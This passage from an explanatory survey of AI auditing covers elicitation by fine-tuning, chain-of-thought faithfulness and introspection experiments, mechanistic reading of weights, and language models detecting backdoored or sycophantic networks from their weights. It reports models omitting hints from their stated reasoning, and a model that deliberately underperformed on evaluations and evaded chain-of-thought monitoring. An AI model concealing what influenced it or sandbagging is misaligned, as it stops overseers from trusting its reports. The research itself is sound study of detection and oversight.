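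Allen-Zhu and Li's first experiment shows that fine-tuning can miss facts even when nobody has tried to hide them. Their model had stored the employers of all 100,000 people. Fine-tuning it on questions about 50,000 of them taught it to answer nearly perfectly about those people, but didn't bring out the employers of the rest. Fine-tuning can add knowledge without revealing any, so a fair test has to use facts that the training examples neither contain nor imply. That is possible with birthdays, but not with most skills. Deeb and Roger say their method can't test whether a model has unlearned how to write code, because that ability would be hard to divide into independent parts. If a model programs better after studying a thousand programs, you can't tell from its score alone how much of the skill it already had.

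Ying and colleagues' own experiment is difficult to interpret for this reason. They trained models to write out linking facts that would help an unchanged copy of the original model answer a question, and rewarded them when the copy got it right. A GPT-4o judge found that over 80% of the linking facts couldn't have come from the material in the prompt. Those facts must have come from the weights or from guesswork, but they may not have been in the weights before the training, which used about 14,000 examples. Better evidence is that training on one set of questions raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score on four other sets from 29.7% to 38.9%, which suggests that it had learned to use what it already stored. The trained model also completed more of the linking facts than an untrained model ten times its size, but the researchers took those facts from the trained model's own correct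 output, so the comparison favored that model.

### Asking a model about itself

Keller compared questioning a model with asking Jordan Peterson what he thinks. Most of the tests so far are more like a general knowledge quiz. A closer parallel to Keller's comparison would be to ask a model why it gave an answer, or what is going on inside it, then check whether the reply is true.

One way to check whether a model discloses what influenced its answer is to add a hint to the question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and a different option at the start. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the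 Claude models, ran similar tests on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models disclosed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on which part of their output one reads. Reasoning models write a long draft before the answer that users see, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compares the two in models with public weights. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the answers, so a user who saw only the answer would usually not learn that the hint had played a part.

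*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right, since an account can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest, but an omission can be as serious as a false statement for anyone who relies on the reasoning to catch bad behaviour. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so counting mentions could mislead in either direction. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a different test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. The results vary with the model and the task.

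A model's answers about its internal state are harder to check, because it was trained on many human descriptions of having thoughts and could imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by inserting a known concept into a Claude model's activations. He recorded the model's activations on a text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and kept the difference as a vector for the concept "all caps". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away.

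Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the best of the Claude models that Lindsey tested, did this about 20% of the time, and only when he injected the vector at the right layer and strength. Lindsey says that the models still usually fail, and that the rest of what they say about the experience may be made up. For example, the experiment could not confirm Opus 4.1's description of the injected thought as "overly intense".

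A related experiment shows how much a model's answer can depend on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which normally denied that anything had happened. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model also got better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected, with the information in its answers rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of the 3.2 or so needed for perfect identification. Even when the model denied noticing anything, its activations had contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Asking this model a plain question would have led to the wrong conclusion, and a white-box method was needed to show that.

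Developers still depend on what models write about their own reasoning to monitor them for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, reported that this had become harder than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

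In some tests, Astra deliberately did badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. A wrong answer from such a model may not mean that it lacks the knowledge, and its written reasoning may not reveal that it failed on purpose. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning in a secret code within ordinary text, but still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

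## Can people work out what a network does from its weights?

An auditor who can't trust a model's answers could examine its weights instead, and this can work for small networks. Researchers have worked out the algorithm that one such network learned, and much of the evidence came straight from its weights. This contradicts Keller's comparison with a dead brain, which suggests that examining the weights would be hopeless whatever tools the auditor had.

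### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, as a clock turns nine o'clock plus seven hours into four o'clock. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the rest right too, so by then it must have found a general method.

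The method turns addition into rotation. Each number gets an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Let $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. The embedding matrix, which holds a vector for each number, turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine these according to two standard identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

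$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Finally, the output matrices score every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when $c$ is the right answer.

The same arithmetic adds 9 and 7 on a clock face, where the 12 positions are 30° apart. Nine o'clock is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Seven o'clock is at 210°, with cosine −0.866 and sine −0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.866, which is 120°, or four o'clock. The score for 4 is then $(-0.5)(-0.5) + (0.866)(0.866) = 1$. The scores for 3 and 5 are 0.866, and the score for 10, directly opposite 4, is −1.

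With 113 positions, the second-best score at any one value of $k$ is very close to the best. When $k$ is 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues could find these five numbers without running the network. They treated the embedding matrix as a sum of waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength. They also multiplied together the last two matrices, which carry the hidden neurons' values to the answer scores. Five of the six frequencies accounted for this product with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. They then ran the network and found that removing any one of the five from its scores made its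 predictions worse, while removing everything except those five made them better. This comes close to a fair test of reading a network from its weights, although they knew the task and were also studying the activations.

To study the middle of the network, they needed its activations, so they ran the network on all the pairs. The directions picked out by the output matrices did carry the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$, with a fit of 93–98%. A simple single-frequency formula described 433 of the 512 hidden neurons well and the other 79 less well. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the network's prediction error by only 3% and didn't change its accuracy. The middle is harder to read because the trigonometric identities require multiplying two numbers that both depend on the input, and multiplying by a fixed matrix can't do that. The network has to build these products using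 its attention step and hundreds of neurons that turn negative numbers into zero.

Another network trained on the same task may use a different method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews the later research, including the 2023 finding by Zhong and colleagues that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. Two such networks could both add perfectly, so their answers alone wouldn't show which method each one used, but examining their weights could. Researchers have also begun to explain why training produces these waves, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a mathematical account for two-layer networks.

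### Where a head looks and what it copies

Some parts of a language model also become readable when one multiplies the right matrices together. Each attention step contains several heads that work in parallel, and every head has four matrices, which researchers call the query, key, value and output matrices. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these matrices matter only in pairs. If $x_i$ is the vector at the current position and $x_j$ the vector at an earlier one, then, leaving out some constants,

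$$\text{attention score} = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j, \qquad \text{what the head copies from } j = (W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The first product, the QK matrix, decides where the head looks. The second, the OV matrix, decides what it brings back from there.

In a model with one attention step and no feed-forward layers, the vectors that reach a head come directly from the embedding matrix $W_E$, and the head's result goes directly to the matrix $W_U$ that scores the next token. Multiplying all of these together gives

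$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

This is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but a researcher can calculate any of them from the weights without running the model on text.

A head that copies tends to raise the score of whichever token it attends to. We can check for this using the eigenvalues of the table, without reading every entry. An eigenvector $v$ of the table $M$ is a vector that $M$ only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that $Mv = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens in $v$ raises the scores of that same mixture. Mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying, though not proof that the head copies every token. The check takes little computation,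 because the nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a much smaller matrix, often 64 by 64. *An induction head in disguise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes running this test on each head of a small model to find one that copies.

The same approach can connect heads in different layers. An earlier head might add to each position a record of the token before it. If a later head's QK matrix matches the current token to that record, the later head can find where the current token last appeared and copy what came next. For example, after a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", another "Harry" would lead the later head to predict "Potter". Elhage and colleagues called the later head an induction head. Multiplying the two heads' matrices together shows whether the later one reads what the earlier one writes.

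Ordinary language models have feed-forward layers between their attention steps, which makes the table much less informative. A head in layer 20 receives vectors that 19 layers have already changed, so a table that starts from the embedding matrix covers only the part of its input that still resembles the original token embeddings.

### Translating weights into words

Geva and colleagues had used the model's final scoring step to turn the value vectors of feed-forward layers into words. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar and colleagues extended this to all of a transformer's weights, including the keys and the attention matrices. The translation doesn't require a forward pass. In the earlier two-pair matrix, the value $(1, 0)$ would translate as "Paris".

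The translation also helps researchers compare networks whose neurons are in different orders. If two models share a vocabulary, they can translate the weights of both into the same words. Dar and colleagues used this to match up the parts of separately trained models.

The method recovers a list of the words that a piece of the network promotes or responds to. It doesn't show when that piece is active or how much it contributes to an answer. If "Paris" tops the list, that suggests the piece has something to do with Paris, but a researcher would need more evidence to conclude that the model has learned that Paris is the capital of France.

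### Splitting the weights into parts

Because many sets of key-value pairs can add up to the same matrix, parameter decomposition looks for a set in which each input needs only a few of the pairs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Here $v_c$ is the key and $u_c$ the value. There can be more pieces than dimensions, so the method can handle superposition.

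A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. The researchers then shrink or remove the others and check that the model's predictions stay the same. Removing all the unneeded pieces at once isn't enough, because two pieces with opposite effects on the output could cancel out and seem unnecessary together. A 2025 version of the method by Bushnaq and colleagues therefore removed random combinations. The 2026 version also searches for the combination whose removal changes the predictions most, and trains the pieces so that the predictions stay the same without it.

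The researchers applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, but covered only about 28 million of them because they left out the embedding and output matrices. The method split the remaining 24 matrices into roughly 10,000 active pieces. Processing an average token required 205 of them. Many pieces responded to recognisable kinds of text, and as a proof of concept the researchers edited some by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. Pieces in the attention matrices usually spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit for a QK or OV analysis.

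The decomposition doesn't alter the original model, so any loss in performance appears only when the pieces replace it. A reconstruction using all the pieces predicted text almost as well as the original, but one using only the pieces marked as needed did about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A short search for damaging combinations had a moderate effect, while a search eight times as long made the predictions almost unrelated to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but they describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" to the longer searches.

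Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, say that this method works poorly on larger models. Their alternative ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output rather than the model's final predictions. To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they showed a language model four passages that activated one piece and a fifth that belonged to another, then asked it to pick the odd one out. For one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, the language model chose correctly 57% of the time with their pieces and 22% with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Guessing would give 20%. Cao and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival, and they decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed 24 together.

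Besides reading the weights, both methods run the model on large amounts of text to learn which pieces belong together. Cao and colleagues argue that the weights by themselves don't determine this. As with the two-pair matrix, the rest of the network's weights could resolve it, but using them generally means running the model.

### Building networks that are easier to read

Another strategy is to train a different kind of network. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, the function between the two matrices stops researchers from simply multiplying them together. A bilinear layer replaces that function with multiplication. It applies two matrices to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry. Each entry of the result is then

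$$g_i(x) = \sum_{j,k} W_{ij}V_{ik}\,x_j x_k$$

The products $W_{ij}V_{ik}$ are fixed numbers that anyone can calculate from the file, and together they give exactly how much each pair of input entries contributes. A layer like this could produce the terms $\cos wa\,\cos wb$ in the addition network directly, without hundreds of neurons to approximate them.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used eigenvectors to break these tables of products into a few important directions. They found interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling, and they describe bilinear layers as performing competitively with the usual kind. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that adding noise during training and penalising large weights made the features easier to interpret. The most widely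 used language models don't have bilinear layers, so the method doesn't work on them as they are.

OpenAI researchers tried removing most of the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of the same overall ability.

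One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. Across the 20 tasks, removing everything outside a circuit preserved the model's performance, and removing only the circuit ruined it.

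Gao and colleagues used the circuit for counting nested brackets to predict an error that they could not have predicted from the model's success on ordinary examples alone. The model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. A long enough list should therefore dilute the signal until the model no longer detects the nesting. They tested this on the complete model, which chose the wrong closing bracket, as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

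Finding these circuits still required running the model, because the researchers identified them by testing which parts each task could do without. Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to trace the quotation circuit without using the task, because its main components have only 41 connections. They think this is much less likely for the bracket circuit, whose main components have 283 connections, plus another 1,217 through components they left out of their explanation.

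In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule could describe what a single weight does. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They counted the rule as correct only if, on new text, restoring the weight where the rule applied undid most of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid little. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one of Gao and colleagues' models, and about 10% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% for an ordinary model trained on the same stories and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million weights. These results make it seem unlikely that an ordinary model can be understood one weight at a time, though a weight can still contribute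 to something interpretable when no short rule covers its effect.

Sparse models need too much computing power to replace ordinary ones, 100–1,000 times as much for the same ability. Gao and colleagues also haven't been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the activations of the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other kind of mark. These results are preliminary and cover only two simple behaviours. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of the sparse models' own computation "remain uninterpreted".

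### How large a network

The most complete of these accounts is still the one for the addition network. GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, seems to be the largest language model with a weight-based account that covers every layer and has passed some direct tests. Cao and colleagues divided its 72 attention and feed-forward matrices into 442,368 pieces. They used the pieces to re-examine a circuit that other researchers had found in 2022. The circuit helps the model finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to choose "Mary" rather than the repeated name. Deleting one pair of pieces from the weights of an attention head largely removed that head's attention to the position that matters for this task.

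That confirms only a small part of the model, and some of the pieces there were coarser than the mechanism seemed to require. One piece responded to any token that follows a name, although the circuit needs information about which name it was. The closest example to factual knowledge is in layer 7, where a piece that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox feeds into another that responds to news in general. This shows that the model connects these organisations with news, which is far less specific than a fact such as Paris being the capital of France. Cao and colleagues analysed only one matrix in Qwen-3-8B, the largest model they tested, and that matrix contains about 0.2% of the weights.

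Going further would require both a reliable way to divide up a large model and enough labour to interpret the parts. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, in models they had designed to be readable. They expect that explaining complex behaviour in more capable models would produce extremely large circuits and might require automated interpreters. They also say such models might do some things in ways that have no simple description, in which case faster interpreters wouldn't be enough.

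## Can a language model read another network's weights?

Since people need a day to trace one small circuit, it makes sense to try automating the work. The weights and the program that runs them determine everything a network will do, so Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asked why researchers don't train a model to turn weights into interpretations. Researchers had already started to, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a field that treats weights as data. But most of these methods predict only coarse properties, such as a network's accuracy or the kind of task it learned, as Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) point out in *Imprint Reader*.

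In November 2026 four MIT researchers claimed that a general-purpose language model could do much more, with no special training. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked in plain English what each network had learned to do. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, they published the results on 2 November in a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Weight-space programming includes writing and repairing weights as well as reading them. Other researchers began checking the claims within days.

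### Four games

The simplest experiment used four networks that had learned to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Astra named all four games without tools or a list of options. Kundu (2026) repeated the study with another model in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. Kundu notes that, for most tests, the post reports only one to four attempts, and that it doesn't explain how the answers were graded.

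Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking the post's results for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They showed the four networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, three times each, and both models named the right game 12 times out of 12. The researchers then shuffled the weights within each matrix, which changed the positions of the values but kept the values themselves, the prompt and the size of the network the same. Both models fell to chance. A model guessing from the prompt or the network's shape would have done as well as before, so both must have been using the arrangement of the weights.

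But shuffling destroys every pattern in a matrix, so it can't show which pattern the models used. Goworek and colleagues found that most of the information was in the first layer. The input to these networks is several 10-by-10 grids, called channels, which encode the positions of the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, along with the previous frame. The prompt identifies each channel. Each square in each channel has 32 weights, one for each hidden neuron.

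Training leaves a record of the board in these weights, because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If the player never enters a square, that input is always 0 in the player's channel, and the 32 weights keep the small random values they had at the start. Squares that the player does visit tend to end up with larger weights. To see the pattern, take the weights $W_{ij}$ from square $j$ to each neuron $i$, compute their overall size,

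$$n_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{32} W_{ij}^2}$$

and colour the square accordingly. In the player's channel, Breakout gives a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Pong gives a column, and Pac-Man gives the corridors of a maze. Sean Goedecke, who wrote a critique of the post, drew maps like these with a few lines of code, and a person can recognise the games in them too. The first layer also holds most of the network. Five channels of 100 squares with 32 weights each come to 16,000 weights, out of about 17,000.

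To see whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the MIT group hadn't used. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles appear in nine holes and the player hits them by standing on a hole and doing nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier version of the network, trained much less, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was clearly reading the weights. But it wrongly thought that the player collected moles by stepping on them and avoided the action that actually whacks them.

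In another game the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra correctly described the downward movement, the hazards and the moving target, but called the game Frogger and did not mention that the ship fires the bullets. The weights may not contain that information, because a network can learn to dodge bullets without representing where they come from. The whacking action is a fairer test, because the weights must make the network choose it at the right moment.

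Astra once inferred a rule that no map shows. In the third game, the player can't leave the middle row and uses "up" and "down" to shoot. In one of three runs, Astra reasoned that these actions had strong weights and must do something other than move the player, so they probably fired at targets above and below. Its confidence in this answer was 64%. In the other two runs, it identified the targets as things to catch.

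To remove the map entirely, Kundu trained networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory instead of a picture of the board. The order of the bytes had nothing to do with positions on the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It identified Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout four times out of five, but it never identified Ms. Pac-Man.

Claude's explanations show how it did this. It found the bytes with unusually large weights, and Kundu confirmed that its choices were almost exactly right. For Breakout and Pong, it then recalled what those bytes stood for from published lists. Byte 99 in Breakout, for example, holds the ball's horizontal position. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man but couldn't remember a list that matched them. So Claude could tell from the weights which inputs mattered, but it relied on memory to know what they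 meant.

### Separating reading from guessing

A language model that knows thousands of published datasets can correctly name a network's training dataset for the wrong reason. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this with image classifiers. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the roughly 125,000 weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. With no tools and no class names, Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence.

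Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. If $W$ is the matrix that produces the ten scores, this only reorders its rows:

$$W' = PW$$

Here $P$ is a matrix that only reorders the network's ten output scores, so the scores themselves and the network's accuracy don't change. A reader that followed the computation from the pixels to the outputs could still work out that output 4 responds to cars, but one that relied on the usual order would think it responds to deer, because deer are normally at 4.

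Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 formed a group. It then concluded that the classes were in the standard order and described 4, 5 and 7 as four-legged animals, when they were cars, ships and trucks. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. Relabelling is a more precise control than shuffling because it leaves the network's structure intact and breaks only the connection between that structure and a remembered list of classes. Claude had made this distinction in the original test: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

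This was a single run, but Claude made similar mistakes with other networks. It mistook a network trained on Japanese characters for one trained on handwritten digits, and said that networks trained on photos of fast food had learned CIFAR-10. It also described a classifier of satellite images, which was 99.57% accurate, as a classifier of animals. It had noticed that a feature for dark green raised the score of output 4, and called that output "frog" when it was the output for trees.

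Some of Claude's other inferences were correct. Training of one of Ahmed's networks had stopped after three updates, and Claude estimated that number correctly. The network keeps a running average of the variance of its activations, which starts at 1 and by default retains 90% of its old value at each update. When the new variances are small, the average is about $0.9^3 = 0.729$ after three updates, and the values in the file were close to that. Calculations like this require only a few numbers from one place. Claude said it had read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the middle ones. Ahmed acknowledges that following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader, so these tests don't show what Claude could do with a calculator.

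In some experiments, Kundu trained three small language models on Python code, English, and Japanese in Roman letters, then removed the parts that connect the vectors with particular characters. Claude could analyse the remaining 7.1 million weights with Python code but couldn't run the model. In all 15 attempts, it found the attention head that copies earlier text. It did this by multiplying the head's matrices together, as Elhage and colleagues had done, although nothing in the prompt suggested this method.

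Claude also said "English" in all 15 attempts, so its five correct answers about the English model aren't evidence that it could read the weights. The failure was in how it interpreted its measurements. It estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75–100 characters and the others 26–38, a useful clue because code uses many symbols, but it explained every estimate as consistent with English. Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts in the MIT study, though with different networks.

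A network's shape can also mislead a model reading its weights. In another test, Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and actions so that every network had eight inputs and four actions. The game LunarLander naturally has this shape, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu changed the shape to ten inputs and five actions, Claude named a different benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts. In the seven attempts where it considered that some inputs might be unused, it identified the task correctly. In one of these, it reasoned that an unused input's weights would still have their starting values, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and correctly named the task as Acrobot.

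Untrained networks test for another kind of guessing, in which a model names something plausible even when there is nothing to find. Claude recognised all ten of Kundu's untrained networks. Kundu also reordered the hidden neurons of trained networks, which changes the file but not what the network does, so a faithful reading should stay the same. Claude's accuracy on the Atari games was similar after the reordering, at 6 out of 8. But this test was easy to pass, because the size $n_j$ of an input's weights is a sum over the neurons and doesn't depend on their order.

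The two studies differ most on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. The MIT group gave Astra two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a language model with 270 million weights, and asked which was sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs when it could see the models' attention patterns on prompts it wrote. Kundu trained three similar pairs, and Claude chose correctly in all six attempts without running either model.

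Claude's method made sense because the sycophantic models had learned to repeat the user's suggested answer, often a letter from A to D or a number from 1 to 4. Claude calculated how strongly each attention head would copy such labels and chose the model with stronger copying. This calculation required the embedding matrix and the vocabulary, which Kundu had given Claude. It isn't clear whether Astra had both.

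Claude's six correct answers covered only three pairs, and it used the same evidence in both attempts on each. If we count pairs rather than answers, the probability of getting them all right by guessing is $1/2^3$, or 12.5%, rather than $1/2^6$, or 1.6%. Claude also named a head in each model where it thought the difference was. None passed Kundu's test, which measured whether the head paid much more attention to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. That test doesn't directly measure copying, so Claude's account of the mechanism remains unconfirmed.

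### Looking for a poisoned model

Finding hidden behaviour is the most important potential use of weight reading. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could question the model for a long time without seeing it. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that the word "SUDO" in angle brackets made them produce gibberish. They gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and asked which was poisoned. Astra could open the files but not run any code.

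When the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all ten runs. When they came only at the end, it chose correctly in seven out of ten, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well 17% of the time. Astra had a good reason for its choice in the first case. Training had clearly changed the input vectors of some tokens in one model but not in the other, and those tokens hardly occur in ordinary text. Astra concluded that they were the trigger, but more probably they were part of the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. In the second case Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

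A harder test used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. Two adapters gave the model a harmless personality, one made it lie, and one made it run a scam. Astra identified the malicious adapter in a pair in 23 of 32 runs. If the runs were independent, guessing would do that well about 1% of the time, but they weren't fully independent because they reused the same four adapters. Astra couldn't say what the malicious adapters did. When the harmful adapter contained a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance. It was right in 13 of 32 runs at one setting of its reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at another.

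Astra did not identify a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tests. Noticing that something is odd could still help an auditor decide which model to examine more closely. But Astra always had two models to compare and was told that one was bad. With a single model, it would also have to determine how much oddness is normal.

### Training a model to read weights

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights specifically to read other networks, whereas Astra and Claude were general-purpose models. The networks it read were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings. The researchers converted each row of a weight matrix into a vector that the model could process like a token, rather than printing the weights as digits, and added a label for the matrix it came from. The model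 saw a new network at every training step, so it couldn't succeed by memorising any of them.

They first tried to teach it to predict a network's output for a given input. When it had to work through a feed-forward step in one go, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The step adds its result to the vector it receives:

$$h_{\mathrm{out}} = h + W_2\,f(W_1 h)$$

Because $h$ also appears in the output, a program that ignored the weights and looked only at $h$ would be right 45.1% of the time, and the reader had found this shortcut. Kabra and colleagues then had the reader perform one matrix-vector multiplication at a time, while ordinary code did everything in between and combined the results. With five of these multiplications for each input, the reader was 99% accurate at predicting the outputs of networks it had never seen.

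A computer can do those multiplications exactly, so this isn't a useful way to run a small transformer. Kabra and colleagues wanted to find out whether a language model could take in another network's weights at all. Their result is little evidence that a model can read weights in the sense that matters for Keller's claim. Simulating a network on one input is another way of running it, and somebody still has to choose the input.

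Their next experiment required no inputs. They trained a reader to answer questions about networks with deliberate faults, such as dead neurons, added noise or an unusually strong attention matrix. None of the training networks had a backdoor, though some had a fairly similar fault, in which one token always pushed the answer towards one class. They then tested the reader on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors, and combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score for each network.

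Results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The reader reached 0.93 on ordinary backdoors and 0.81 on a mixture that included several designed to escape detection. Within the mixture, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 across the four types of backdoor. A simple statistic based on the attention matrices did better than the reader on the mixture's ordinary backdoors, at 0.93, but was about as good as guessing on two types that leave those matrices nearly unchanged or work mainly through other parts of the network.

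The reader caught 94% of ordinary backdoors, but at the same setting it also flagged 20% of clean networks. That would be a serious problem if backdoors were rare. If 100 out of 10,000 networks had one, the reader would flag 94 of them along with 1,980 clean networks, so fewer than one in twenty flagged networks would have a backdoor.

It also seems to detect unusual statistics rather than the backdoor's mechanism. Kabra and colleagues say so, and one of their comparisons supports it. When they started the reader's training from the version that had learned to simulate networks, its score on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73. The simulation training helped with ordinary backdoors but hurt with most of the others. The method will also be hard to extend to larger networks, because the number of weight vectors grows with the network, and putting them all into a language model becomes impractical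 beyond a few million weights.

### Reading what changed

Many audits start with a model that someone has fine-tuned from a public one. The auditor can then subtract the old weights from the new ones and read only the difference:

$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{new}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}$$

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's cancels out everything the two have in common, including most of what the base model learned from its enormous training set. The difference comes only from the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning also keeps the neurons in the same order, so it makes sense to compare the weights position by position, which it wouldn't for two models trained separately.

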